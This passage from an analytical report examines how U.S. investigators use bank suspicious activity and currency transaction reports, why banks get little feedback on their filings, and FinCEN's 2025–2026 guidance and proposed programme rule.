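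The 275 in his title is also too low. He presents it as the number of investigations that began with any BSA report, but it comes from applying the 10.4% share for SARs alone to his estimate of 2,631 investigations. These corrections don't weaken his main point much, since eight or nine out of ten IRS-CI investigations still began in some other way.

There is a smaller discrepancy over how many main subjects had a SAR. FinCEN gives 79.7% as a share of the cases that had some filing, which would be about 71% of all cases. IRS (2026), the press release for the metrics, gives nearly 80% as a share of all investigations. The press release is probably right, because the metrics list the 79.7% for SARs next to 66.8% for CTRs, which is explicitly a share of all investigations opened.

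The origination share has fallen since 2022. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) reports that, according to IRS-CI, 13% of its investigations in fiscal 2020 and 2021 began with BSA reports. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2022* (2023) put the share at 15.8% for 2022, and it had fallen to 11.7% by 2025. Over the same three years, the match share rose from 84.2% to 88.6%. More filings may have made it more likely that a suspect already had one, without making the reports more useful for starting cases.

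By IRS-CI's own count, BSA data was the first signal in about one in nine of its investigations, although the agency's head, Guy Ficco, said the data is "often the first signal that something isn't right". The count may leave out some cases in which a report raised the alarm. IRS-CI leads or takes part in SAR review teams in 94 federal court districts, and these teams look for promising reports and assign the leads to whichever federal agency suits them. A lead that goes to another agency wouldn't appear in IRS-CI's figures.

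### What a match doesn't show

Judging whether 88.6% is high requires knowing how many similar people who aren't under investigation also have a filing. A restaurant owner who deposits a lot of cash may have dozens of CTRs without anyone suspecting him of anything. The IRS metrics don't include this comparison, but they do show that the share depends on the type of crime. From fiscal 2023 to 2025, it was 99% for refund fraud and similar false claims but 63% for employment tax evasion.

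An investigation can also prompt a bank to file a report. If a grand jury subpoenaed the Ohio landscaper's records, his bank might review the account and file its first SAR on him. That SAR would count as a match, even though the bank filed it after the case opened. The published figures don't separate reports filed before a case opened from those filed after, and IRS-CI officials told GAO that they don't track the time between a report's filing and its use.

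Some accounts count matches, or even searches, as uses. ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026) says that investigators used filings in nearly every case. The claim is based on IRS-CI searching BSA data in 94% of its cases, a figure that includes searches that found nothing.

The conviction rate is also easy to misread. FinCEN reports a 98% conviction rate for cases with a BSA filing that IRS-CI recommended for prosecution in fiscal 2023 to 2025, while IRS-CI's overall conviction rate in 2025 was 89%. The two rates almost certainly count different things, so the gap between them can't show whether the filings help prosecutors win. About 89% of the recommended cases had a filing, so if both rates were calculated the same way, only about a fifth of the defendants in the remaining cases could have been convicted, which is hard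 to believe.

### The FBI's 20,132 reports

FinCEN's review for fiscal 2025 also shows how many SARs named subjects of FBI investigations in five programmes.

| FBI programme | Subjects named in SARs | SARs | Active investigations linked to a SAR or CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex financial crime | 5,257 | 14,167 | 38.8% |
| Organised crime and drugs | 1,353 | 2,173 | 47.6% |
| Public corruption | 848 | 1,990 | 27.4% |
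| Transnational organised crime (foreign terrorist organisations) | 581 | 1,166 | 32.8% |
| International terrorism | 279 | 636 | 15.1% |
| Total | 8,318 | 20,132 | – |

The match shares in the last column are much lower than IRS-CI's. They were similar the year before, ranging from 16% to 40%, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

The 20,132 SARs equal about 0.4% of the 4.8 million that firms filed that year. This is a minimum for one agency, and it excludes the FBI's other programmes and the hundreds of other agencies that can search the reports. It also covers only one year, although an agent may find a SAR from 2025 useful in 2028, and includes only SARs that name the subject of an investigation. If an agent learned something about the foreign trading firm from the SAR on the landscaper, that SAR might not count unless the landscaper was also a subject.

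The 0.4% isn't a follow-up rate even for the FBI. A link means only that a subject's name is in a SAR, not that an agent read the SAR or acted on it. The true follow-up rate could be higher, because of what the table leaves out, or lower, if agents ignored many of the linked reports.

Officials in the Justice Department's Criminal Division told GAO that they may review more than 100 BSA reports for one investigation, though only some are useful. In the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's awards in fiscal 2025, investigators reviewed 16,172 BSA reports, or about 437 per case. Those cases are unusual and the total includes CTRs, but the total is not far below the number of SARs that the FBI linked to more than 8,000 people.

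The FBI also arrested 5,957 people tied to BSA reports in fiscal 2025, and 2,795 such people were convicted. Anthony divides the arrests by all 28.7 million BSA reports filed that year and gets a "success rate" of 0.02%. He considers this generous, because it assumes that a report prompted every arrest. But the calculation counts only FBI arrests, and three-quarters of the reports are CTRs, which banks file whether or not they suspect anyone.

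### Where the 4% comes from

The 4% figure comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 Bank Policy Institute study of 19 member banks with assets ranging from about $50 billion to more than $500 billion. In 2017, the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs. Some of the banks kept records of law-enforcement inquiries, and at the median bank in that group, 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry.

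Later accounts leave out most of these details. The Bank Policy Institute itself has since said that only about 4% of the 640,000 SARs led to any follow-up from law enforcement. American Banker's *Is there a better way to fight money laundering* gives the same figure. Four percent of 640,000 is about 25,600 SARs, a number the survey did not report.

The median bank's rate can't be applied to the total number of SARs in this way. Suppose three banks file 100,000, 10,000 and 5,000 SARs and receive inquiries about 1%, 4% and 12% of them. The median rate is 4%, but the rate for all their SARs combined is 1.7%. If the largest and smallest banks swapped rates, the median would still be 4%, but the combined rate would be 10.8%.

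The survey also counted only uses that the banks could see. If an agent uses the SAR on the landscaper to understand the trading firm but never contacts the Ohio bank, the bank has nothing to record. The number of inquiries therefore probably understates how many reports investigators used, although they often have a reason to contact the bank because it holds the supporting documents.

The survey covered no small banks and no money services businesses, which file about a quarter of all SARs. The 4% is best read as a measure of how rarely the large banks that kept count heard back after filing. It doesn't show how American investigators use SARs in general.

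The survey's figure for CTRs was 0.44%, but this was an average, not a median, so dividing the SAR figure by it doesn't show how much more useful SARs are. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that investigators ask about SARs much more often than about CTRs.

### Where the 10% comes from

The 10% figure comes from *From Suspicion to Action* (2017), a study by Europol, the European Union's police agency. Europol used figures from EU countries' FIUs for 2006 to 2014 and found that authorities investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports further, a share that hadn't changed since 2006.

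Britain and the Netherlands received more than 65% of the reports, so the European figure depends heavily on them. One would expect a low rate from the Dutch system, which collects "unusual" transactions widely and sorts them afterwards.

Europol's 10% figure measures what authorities did with the reports, while the Bank Policy Institute's 4% measures how often banks heard from investigators. The gap therefore doesn't show that European police make better use of reports than American police do.

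Even in 2017, the year with the lowest share, the Italian police found more than 10% of reports relevant. But they were judging whether a report deserved more attention, which is an earlier and easier test than whether anyone investigated it.

### The case for a searchable store

Defenders of the system say that a low follow-up rate understates how useful the reports are, because investigators also search old reports when they have a new question. The chair of the committee that oversees Britain's reporting system argued in the National Crime Agency's *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) Annual Report 2017* (2017) that SARs give the police information from private firms that they otherwise wouldn't see.

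FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches of BSA data in fiscal 2025, which seems to support this view. However, 61.38 million of them, or 96%, came through integrated access, in which federal agencies search the data from their own computer systems. Users of FinCEN's own tool, BSA Search, made only 2.52 million.

It isn't clear what counts as one of the 61.38 million searches. GAO found that FinCEN doesn't track how agencies use the data inside their own systems, and that those systems record activity in different ways. At IRS-CI, for example, the system records that a user accessed a CTR whenever she loads a page that combines information from several sources, even if she never looks at the CTR. If agencies log searches in a similar way, many of the searches may be poor evidence that anyone wanted a bank's report.

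IRS-CI made 3.9 million of the year's searches, or about 1,400 for each investigation it opened. It has roughly 2,000 special agents, so that is about eight searches per agent per working day, few enough that people could have typed most of them. We can't assume the same of the tens of millions of searches at other agencies.

The number of cases is more informative. GAO found that agencies searched FinCEN's database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, 31% more than in 2014. In its survey of 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, more than 72% said they had used BSA reports between 2015 and 2018. GAO designed the survey to be representative of those agencies, and the margin of error was at most three percentage points. This is the best evidence that the reports are widely used, though it doesn't show how much difference they made.

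Some uses are minor. Anthony says that William Fox, a former director of FinCEN, once asked the FBI what it did with the data and was told it was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address. Anthony compares this to a phone book. Confirming an address can save an agent time, but that is a weak reason to collect millions of descriptions of customers' behaviour.

### FinCEN's survey of its users

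FinCEN also surveys people who use BSA Search, and about 1,400 responded in fiscal 2025. Of those who query the data, 91% found it valuable for detecting and deterring crime, and 86% of respondents said the data had been used to open a new investigation or examination.

The survey's 86% is a share of people and the IRS-CI figure of less than 12% is a share of investigations, so both can be correct, although Anthony argues that they conflict. For example, if ten agents each open ten cases, and each agent starts one of them from a report, then all ten agents have used reports to open a case, but only 10% of the cases started from a report.

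The low response rate is a more serious problem. FinCEN discloses that its response rates are below 80%, but they may be far lower, since GAO found that only 2% to 10% of the people FinCEN surveyed from 2018 to 2022 responded. GAO also found that FinCEN didn't check whether those who answered differed from those who didn't. People who rarely use the database, or gave up on it, have less reason to fill in a survey about it. The 91% therefore shows that many users are satisfied, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the share of all users who are. In January 2026 FinCEN told GAO that it had redesigned the 2025 surveys and asked its contractor to analyse this bias.

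### How many reports does anyone open?

GAO's study of currency transaction reports (CTRs) comes closest to measuring what share of filed reports investigators look at. Firms filed more than 167 million CTRs from fiscal 2014 to 2023, and by the end of that period law enforcement agencies had accessed about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal.

GAO also combined the portal's records with those from agencies' own systems for fiscal 2023. That year, agencies accessed between 3.9 and 4.2 million of the CTRs filed since 2014, or less than 3%. This figure covers only one year, and agencies may open others later.

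Access records can overstate or understate how much investigators use the reports. A portal user can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any of them. She can also read a CTR's main details on the results screen without opening it, which leaves no record of access. A high access rate can also result partly from false matches. In fiscal 2023, agencies accessed 52% of the CTRs that named more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3% of all CTRs. Forms with that many names match many searches, but some officials told GAO that they are hard to interpret and tend to produce false matches.

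These rates can't be applied to SARs. Department of Homeland Security officials told GAO that CTRs mostly reflect lawful activity and are less relevant than SARs. The closest figures for SARs concern structuring. Firms reported more than 900,000 structuring activities a year from 2019 to 2023, and agencies accessed SARs on structuring more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022 through the portal alone. Investigators seem to open these SARs far more readily than CTRs. Dividing the second figure by the first wouldn't give the share of these SARs that investigators open, because several people may open the same SAR and one SAR can list several structuring activities.

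### From opening a report to convicting someone

Much less is known about what happens after an investigator opens a report. In 2021, Congress told the Justice Department to produce yearly statistics on how often BSA reports contribute to arrests and convictions. The department's first report, in January 2022, didn't include those statistics because the agencies the department asked hadn't collected the data. No law or regulation defines what it means to "use" a report, so two agencies could count the same case differently.

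The Secret Service told GAO that it used BSA reports in 313 investigations in 2020 and 275 in 2021. The agency could look up how those cases ended but didn't do so routinely. GAO's 2022 review therefore contains counts of use from two agencies, but no estimate of how many convictions would have failed without the reports.

GAO recommended in 2024 that the Justice Department lead an effort to collect the outcomes of money laundering investigations across the government. The department planned to build on the database of its organised crime and drug task forces. Those task forces ceased operations in July 2025, and GAO still listed the recommendation as open in 2026.

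### The privacy objection

If the government keeps reports because someone may need them later, it has to keep information on a great many people it will never investigate. According to a House bill reproduced by LegiPlex, FinCEN has collected more than 36 million suspicious activity reports and 322 million currency transaction reports since 2001.

Anthony bases his main objection on how seldom the reports start investigations. The usual reason for making banks report their customers is that crimes would otherwise go unnoticed. He argues that if the reports mostly help after investigators have noticed a crime, investigators could instead get a warrant for the bank's records. On this view, each of the 63.9 million searches should have required a warrant.

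His argument works best when investigators already know where a suspect banks. It works less well for the federal agent investigating the foreign trading firm, because she couldn't have named the landscaper or his bank in a warrant request.

Section 314(a) of the Patriot Act gives agencies another way to find accounts. They can ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts or have handled transactions for someone reasonably suspected of terrorism or money laundering. In fiscal 2025, agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. A request about the trading firm might have turned up the landscaper's wire without the government already having a file on him. But agencies can't use these requests for most other crimes, and the response wouldn't have included the Ohio bank's explanation of why the deposits looked odd.

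GAO asked law enforcement agencies what they could have used instead of CTRs. An estimated 91% could have used bank records, but only 51% could have done so about as efficiently. An estimated 66% could have used 314(a) requests, and 25% could have done so about as efficiently. Losing CTRs would therefore slow many investigations and stop fewer entirely. Losing SARs would probably hinder investigations more, because a bank's ordinary records don't contain its suspicions.

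Keeping so much data also requires controlling who sees it. Treasury's inspector general found that FinCEN had given users from 11 agencies access to a program on its data platform without written agreements, according to FedScoop's *Treasury watchdog finds poor data practices in financial crimes unit*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, had bulk access for more than a decade without one, until FinCEN cut it off in 2022. One FinCEN list showed 13 agencies with bulk access and another showed 14, but the auditors found 11. FinCEN accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. These were failures of record-keeping and control rather than proven misuse, but they make it harder to assure customers that only authorized people can read reports about them.

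One compromise would be to delete reports that nobody has opened within a set number of years. Until June 2024, FinCEN's policy was to keep CTRs accessible indefinitely. GAO found that agencies accessed 5.7% of CTRs through the portal within three years of filing, and 7.6% of the oldest group within nine years. Keeping 100 CTRs for six more years therefore led to about two more being opened. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because agencies use old CTRs more on their own systems. FinCEN would have to publish the same figures for SARs to set a sensible limit for them, since SARs may well stay useful for longer than CTRs.

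## What do banks learn about the reports they file?

The compliance officer who reported the Ohio landscaper will probably never find out whether he was laundering money. If an investigator asks her bank for the supporting documents, she will know that somebody opened the report, but not whether it helped. Such requests are rare, and banks hear nothing about most of the reports they file.

Banks mostly receive general advice. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN published 12 alerts, advisories, notices and trend analyses, on subjects such as Iranian oil smuggling and the use of deepfakes to defraud banks. Banks can use these to decide what to look for, but not to learn whether their past reports were any good. FinCEN used to publish a periodical about SARs and their use, *The SAR Activity Review*, but its officials told GAO that single-topic advisories had replaced it.

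Some firms also meet officials, for example through an advisory group or the FinCEN Exchange, a voluntary partnership. FinCEN began giving some firms feedback on their own reports in 2017, and some law enforcement agencies brief individual firms. GAO found in 2019 that these efforts were irregular and involved relatively few firms. In March 2025, the tax investigators announced CI-FIRST, which IRS (2025) describes as a way to share more information with financial institutions.

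A bank may also get a letter from FinCEN if its reports contributed to a case nominated for FinCEN's awards, which honour investigators who made good use of BSA reports. In fiscal 2025, reports from 1,414 firms contributed to nominated cases. That is equal to about 12% of the number of firms that filed a SAR in 2022, although some of the 1,414 may have contributed only CTRs. But the nominated cases drew on only a tiny share of the reports that firms file in a year. They were also all successful prosecutions, so no firm learns from these letters that its reports were useless.

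### Why the outcome gets lost

In August 2022, GAO found that FinCEN couldn't give banks comprehensive feedback because law enforcement agencies largely didn't record how they used the reports. Justice Department officials said their case systems don't track the sources of evidence in enough detail. Suppose the report on the landscaper leads an agent to his bank records, and prosecutors use those records to convict him. The case file will contain the records, but probably no note that the report led to them.

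FinCEN can count searches of its database, but it can't connect them to court outcomes. In a study completed in 2020, it asked agencies for data on how the reports had affected their cases. The agencies collected such data inconsistently or not at all, and FinCEN concluded that it would need standardised data from them.

That is a lot to ask when 464 agencies can search the reports. The Justice Department contacted only 18 for its first report on the subject, and still got no reply from the tax investigators (IRS-CI) or the Secret Service, which both keep some figures. The IRS-CI employee responsible for the request had left, and Secret Service officials said they knew of no request. The office that wrote the report had no plan to follow up, and told GAO that each agency should decide how to track its use of suspicious activity reports.

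Secrecy also makes it hard to link reports to cases. Prosecutors commonly leave SARs out of court filings because disclosing them is banned, so court records don't show which reports mattered. Grand jury rules further limit what agencies can track. Justice Department officials cited the disclosure rules as one reason for leaving BSA reports out of the department's plan to improve its data. GAO replied that the rules restrict information about individual reports, not summary figures. GAO seems to be right, since IRS-CI publishes summary figures every year.

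Cases also take a long time. If an agent finds the report on the landscaper after a year and a half and a trial ends two years later, the bank could hear the result three and a half years after filing. By then, the officer may have left and the bank may have replaced its software. Justice Department officials told GAO that, with their current systems, it would cost too much to search the files at the end of each case for the reports investigators had used. Recording a report's use when an investigator first uses it would presumably cost less. IRS-CI already does something like this when it records which cases began with a report.

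### What Congress required, and what happened

In 2019, GAO recommended that FinCEN review options for publishing regular figures on how useful the reports are, and ways for law enforcement to give individual firms regular feedback. Congress then put several feedback duties into the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law as part of a defence bill, U.S. Congress' *H. R. 6395* (2021).

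| Duty | What has happened |
|---|---|
| The Justice Department must produce yearly statistics on how agencies use the reports and what results | The first report, in January 2022, lacked the main statistics; the second, for fiscal 2022, had some more |
| FinCEN must periodically tell each firm, in summary, about SARs that proved useful | In 2022, FinCEN was relying on its existing programmes |
| FinCEN must seek feedback from a cross-section of compliance officers and discuss trends with them | In 2022, FinCEN was relying on its existing programmes |
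| FinCEN must publish threat patterns and trends at least twice a year | FinCEN had published more than a dozen analyses by March 2026, including two in fiscal 2025 |
| FinCEN must set up an Office of Domestic Liaison to work with firms | FinCEN still listed this as a task in its budget request for fiscal 2026 |

The duty to tell each firm about its useful SARs would help the Ohio bank most, but it is weak. It applies only "to the extent practicable", and FinCEN officials told GAO that with their resources they couldn't practicably give every firm individual feedback. The law also allows but doesn't require FinCEN to withhold anything that relates to "an ongoing or closed investigation". A report that helped investigators nearly always relates to an investigation, so this exception could cover almost everything Congress wanted banks to hear. GAO describes the exception more narrowly, as covering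 investigations that affect national security, but the law treats investigations and national security as separate grounds.

FinCEN's web page *The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020*, which lists the agency's work under the law, has an entry for the trend analyses but none for feedback to individual firms. In announcing its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2023*, FinCEN presented the annual review as information on how useful the reports are. But the review contains national totals, from which the Ohio bank can't learn anything about its own reports.

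The liaison office was supposed to provide more of that individual feedback. In 2022, FinCEN had no extra money for the office and had hired nobody for it. Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* (2026) notes that FinCEN blames a lack of resources for its delays in carrying out the law. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave FinCEN about $185 million, $5 million less than the administration had requested. The Justice Department sends its yearly statistics to the Treasury, but the law doesn't require it to send them to Congress, which might otherwise press for better ones.

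GAO has nevertheless closed both of its 2019 recommendations on feedback as implemented. It had asked FinCEN only to review its options, and it accepted the 2020 study, the new legal duties and the planned office as enough. GAO has also closed its two 2022 recommendations, in which it asked the Justice Department to include BSA reports in its work on better data and to involve its statisticians in the yearly report. The department has since surveyed its agencies about what they can record, and GAO says the department "may be able" to provide more statistics in future. All four recommendations could therefore be closed without a bank hearing anything new about its reports.

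One later recommendation is still open. GAO found that by November 2023, FinCEN had described its progress on only 19 of the 31 sections it had to carry out under the law. In January 2026, FinCEN told GAO that it had revised its web page, but it still had no formal plan for regular updates.

### How silence teaches a bank the wrong lesson

A bank that wants to improve its monitoring software needs to know which alerts were worth raising. For most alerts, its only evidence is whether its own staff filed a report.

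In an invented example, a large bank's software raises 1,000 alerts a year about shops that deposit cash and 1,000 about first-time wires to foreign firms. The bank's officers believe that examiners expect reports on cash, so they file on 60% of the cash alerts but only 10% of the wire alerts. In fact, 1% of the cash alerts and 8% of the wire alerts involve crime, but the bank doesn't know this. Because the cash alerts seem so much more productive, it lowers the limit that triggers them and raises the limit for wires. If the percentages stay the same, this is what happens:

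| | Cash alerts | Wire alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts before the change | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Reports filed | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Alerts that involve crime | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Alerts after the change | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Reports filed | 900 | 50 | 950 |
| Alerts that involve crime | 15 | 40 | 55 |

The software has improved on the bank's own measure, because 47.5% of alerts now lead to a report, up from 35%. But the analysts see only 55 criminal cases a year, down from 90. The bank is also less likely to discover its mistake, because it looks at half as many wires.

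Software that learns from past cases can make the same mistake. Developers train it on examples labeled with the answer it should give. If the labels are "filed" and "not filed", the software learns to imitate the officers, and it treats a report filed out of caution as a correct answer. Testing it on other past cases won't reveal the problem, because the same officers decided those too. For example, a bank that trained its software on old decisions to report restaurants for ordinary cash deposits could keep flagging them long after the October 2025 guidance.

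U.S. Bank's method of investigating activity just below its alert limits wouldn't fully solve this. It can show that the limits miss activity that staff find suspicious, but it still depends on the staff's own judgement. Requests from investigators are a more independent sign that a report was useful, though a report that prompts no request may still have been useful.

The problem is smaller for some kinds of fraud. If someone steals a customer's check, the customer usually complains, and the bank learns that its suspicion was right. Money laundering seldom has a victim who would call the bank.

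The lack of feedback also makes firms' claims about their own reports hard to judge. The law firm that told the Law Commission that almost none of its reports were of general use had little way of knowing whether this was true.

### Do reports improve when filers hear more?

The best available evidence on how feedback affects the quality of reports comes from Britain, but it's thin. Officials at the British FIU told GAO that they had moved staff away from working with filers to process a growing number of SARs, and that the quality of the reports then fell. In its 2018 evaluation, the Financial Action Task Force also concluded that the lack of feedback appeared to make British reports much less relevant and valuable. Neither account includes a measurement of quality before and after. Whatever increased the number of reports might also have lowered their quality.

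The British unit later expanded its outreach to include an online magazine, podcasts, webinars, and booklets with examples of how police used particular SARs. In a survey it published in February 2022, an average of 95% of respondents found each kind of outreach at least somewhat useful. But only 30% had read a recent publication, and 77% of those found it useful or very useful, so about 23% of all respondents had both read it and found it useful. The survey covered only filers' opinions of the outreach, so it doesn't show whether their reports improved.

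Australia's unit inspects firms itself, so it can tell them directly how well they are complying. In 2021 it also ran 12 workshops for 154 newly registered businesses, partly on how to write good reports, and 91% of those surveyed said they understood the requirements better. In 2019–20 it received about 650 suspicious activity reports per employee, compared with about 8,800 at FinCEN, partly because its staff also carry out inspections, which other agencies mostly do in the United States.

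GAO's comparison also included Canada's unit. None of the units it compared provides comprehensive statistics linking reports to legal outcomes. The British unit comes closest, providing limited figures on the money involved when authorities act on requests for consent. The foreign examples therefore can't show what would happen if banks learned the results of their own reports, though they do suggest that talking to filers helps.

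### Checking a random sample

The government could give banks much better information by thoroughly investigating a small number of reports. Suppose investigators had looked into all 100 of the bank's wire reports in the first year and a random 100 of its 600 cash reports. If the officers had picked out criminals no better than chance, the investigators could expect to find about eight criminals in the wire reports and one in the cash reports. That would probably stop the bank from tuning its software in the wrong direction.

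The choice has to be random because investigators normally follow up the reports that look most promising or fit their current priorities. A bank that heard only about those cases would learn which reports investigators prefer to pursue, and these may not be the ones that point to crime.

Even a random sample would mislead banks if investigators counted only convictions. Structuring is often fairly easy to prove from a bank's records, while a case about foreign wires may need help from another country. If 1% of cash reports and 8% of wire reports involved crime, and prosecutors convicted half of the criminals in the cash reports but only one in 20 of those in the wire reports, 100 cash reports would produce an average of 0.5 convictions and 100 wire reports 0.4. The cash reports would look slightly better, although the wire reports were eight times as likely to involve crime. Investigators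 could avoid some of this bias by recording whether they found good evidence of a crime, or learned something new from the report, without waiting for a verdict.

A sample of filed reports also can't show what the bank missed. In the example, 72 of the 80 criminal wires are among the 900 alerts for which the bank filed no report. To find them, investigators would have to look into customers the bank had already cleared, which is much harder to justify.

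Feedback could also warn suspects. If the Ohio bank learned that its report on the landscaper had been useful, it might close his account, or an employee might tell him. Giving banks only totals, after a delay, would reduce this risk at a large bank but wouldn't help much at a small one, where a total for a handful of SARs can easily point to one customer. The Treasury could start with the ten largest filers, which file nearly half of all SARs. The 2020 law already lets it set confidentiality rules for information it gives to banks under the Justice Department's reporting programme.

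Investigators' time may be the biggest obstacle. Checking 100 reports from each of those ten firms would take 1,000 inquiries, nearly twice the number of analyses FinCEN supplied to investigators and other users in fiscal 2025. Many of the inquiries would probably concern customers who had done nothing wrong.

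## What has been tried to get fewer or better reports?

Better feedback would take up investigators' time, which is already short. Governments have mostly tried instead to change how banks decide whether to file, how supervisors judge banks, how reports are sorted after they arrive, and what software banks and agencies use.

### Four answers about the decision to file

According to WilmerHale, the answers that FinCEN and the bank regulators issued in October 2025 were meant to relieve what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called "pain points" for banks. The agencies didn't change the law, but told banks that it had never required some of the things they were doing.

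In the first answer, FinCEN confirms that cash transactions near $10,000 don't by themselves require a bank to file a report. But the bank must still have a programme that can detect structuring. Deposits like the Ohio landscaper's would probably still raise an alert, and an analyst would still have to look for signs of intent, so the bank would avoid filing a report but still do most of the work that comes before one.

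The second and third answers deal with customers the bank has already reported. In October 2000, FinCEN tried to lighten banks' work by suggesting that they report continuing activity at least every 90 days. Over the years, people came to read the suggestion as a duty to do a separate review of each reported customer. According to the second answer, no such duty exists, and a bank may rely on its ordinary monitoring.

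The third answer gives a timetable for banks that want to keep the 90-day cycle. If a bank detects the activity on day 0 and files on day 30, the next period ends on day 120 and the follow-up report is due on day 150. A bank that drops the cycle must file on the normal deadlines. If its software flagged the landscaper every month, it might file more often than before, so some banks have a reason to keep the cycle.

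The fourth answer, that banks need not document a decision not to file, could save the most paperwork. FinCEN had only encouraged these notes, in 2006 guidance, but later enforcement orders demanded better ones. The 90-day suggestion became a requirement in much the same way. The main reason to doubt that the four answers will last is that examiners have twice come to treat advice as a requirement and could do so again.

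It's too early to see an effect in the annual totals, because fiscal 2025 ended nine days before the answers came out. FinCEN published its review of that year in April 2026, according to *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley. On the same schedule, figures for the first full year under the new answers would appear in spring 2027.

FinCEN's public query tool can't show whether banks are filing fewer repeat reports, because it counts only original ones. If banks stopped filing repeat reports altogether, FinCEN's full total could fall by several hundred thousand. The actual fall should be smaller, since banks must still report suspicious activity that they notice.

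Other policies may push the number of SARs up in the meantime. President Trump has ordered FinCEN to advise banks on spotting suspicious activity allegedly tied to undocumented immigrants, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026). Another order, described in Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), requires money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to file CTRs on cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000 until March 2027. Businesses could then file SARs on customers who keep their transfers just under $1,000. A rise or fall in the 2026 total will therefore be weak evidence of the four answers' effect unless FinCEN publishes separate figures for repeat reports and for reports on structuring alone.

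### Judging the programme instead of the single report

A bank will keep filing weak reports if it expects an examiner to punish it for leaving out one that turns out to matter. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule on how supervisors should judge a bank's anti-money-laundering programme, which includes its monitoring, staff and written procedures.

Under the proposal, a programme is "effective" if the bank has established and maintains it. To establish a programme, a bank needs independent testing, staff training, a responsible officer in the United States, and controls based on an assessment of its own risks. To maintain it, the bank must carry it out "in all material respects".

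Regulators could still act freely against a bank that never established a proper programme. If the bank had established one, they could take enforcement action or a significant supervisory action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. A bank regulator using powers delegated by FinCEN would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking a significant supervisory action, and consider FinCEN's views.

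If the Ohio bank has a sound programme and its officer wrongly clears the landscaper, that looks like an isolated mistake, and the bank should be safe. U.S. Bank would not have been safe, because its capped alerts closely resemble FinCEN's examples of serious failures, which include ignored warnings, inadequate resources and monitoring systems that miss a material volume of transactions.

The proposal also tells banks to move staff and money from lower-risk customers to higher-risk ones. A 2024 version, which FinCEN has withdrawn, only asked banks to take both kinds of customer into account. Commenters feared that examiners would still penalise banks for doing less about low-risk customers. They asked for the wording of the 2020 law, which says more resources should go to higher-risk customers "rather than" lower-risk ones, and the new proposal uses it.

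In 2020, FinCEN considered defining an effective programme partly by whether it gave the authorities highly useful information. The 2026 definition covers only whether the bank set up the required programme and follows it.

Usefulness has a smaller role in FinCEN's proposed program rule. According to Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, a law firm's note, the proposal is meant to encourage banks to give officials highly useful information, for example by joining the FinCEN Exchange or answering 314(a) requests, and to produce "demonstrable outputs" with their own analysis. These activities and outputs are easier to observe than the value of a bank's ordinary SARs, which hardly anyone measures. A bank could do well on them and still file thousands of SARs that nobody needs.

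The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026. The Federal Reserve did not join the other bank regulators in April, but published a matching proposal of its own in July. K2 Integrity, a consultancy, says FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after it becomes final, so a final rule issued in December 2026 wouldn't apply until December 2027.

### Smarter or weaker supervision?

Haque reports that the proposal has started a debate about whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. Supporters think examiners now push banks into useless work. Hill and Davidson (2026), the Republicans who chair the House Financial Services Committee and its subcommittee on illicit finance, welcomed a move away from "box checking and low-value reporting". ICBA (2026), a trade group for community banks, asked FinCEN to say clearly that an effective programme need not be perfect.

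There is a good argument for removing the serious risk a bank faces from a single missed report, because the bank can then be selective about what it reports. Takáts recommends moderate fines for the same reason. FinCEN's announcement, reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs*, adds that examiners should not substitute their subjective judgement for a bank's reasonably designed programme. That would help the officer in a doubtful case, where two careful people can disagree.

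The strongest opposing concern is that a bank might write an impressive programme and do little with it. FinCEN warned against such "paper programs". In its example, a bank's own testing shows that a new type of customer is high-risk. If the bank keeps treating those customers as low-risk, its programme is no longer reasonably designed, and the bank loses the protection.

The harder cases lie between one mistake and an obvious collapse. Suppose a bank with good procedures misses 400 suspicious wires in a year because one data feed is incomplete. Whether that counts as a material failure may depend on the size of the bank, what the wires were for, and how soon somebody noticed. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't define "in all material respects". A cautious officer who can't tell which failures are material may keep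 filing as before.

Low-risk customers could also become more attractive to criminals. If launderers learn that banks have moved staff away from monitoring small shops, they can buy some. The proposal requires banks to update their risk assessments promptly when they know, or have reason to know, of a significant change, but a bank that has stopped looking closely at shops may be slow to notice such a change.

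The new limits may matter less than either side thinks. *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Subject to Inquiry, describes them as a change of emphasis that continues the direction of existing supervisory guidance. FinCEN also says the limits apply to actions based on the programme rule, but the duty to file SARs is in a separate regulation. If the final rule keeps that division, regulators might still penalise missed reports directly.

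The limits also wouldn't bind everyone who can punish a bank. In July 2026, New York's state regulator announced a $50 million settlement with Swedbank over information the bank had withheld.

Large federal penalties have also continued. In August 2026, FinCEN imposed $125 million on UBS Financial Services, its second action against the firm and its largest against a broker-dealer. Bank of America then received a $1.2 billion fine (Meizlish 2026, *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine for Illicit Finance*). These cases fit a policy of punishing serious failures and leaving small ones alone, but a compliance officer may conclude from the headlines only that fines are getting bigger.

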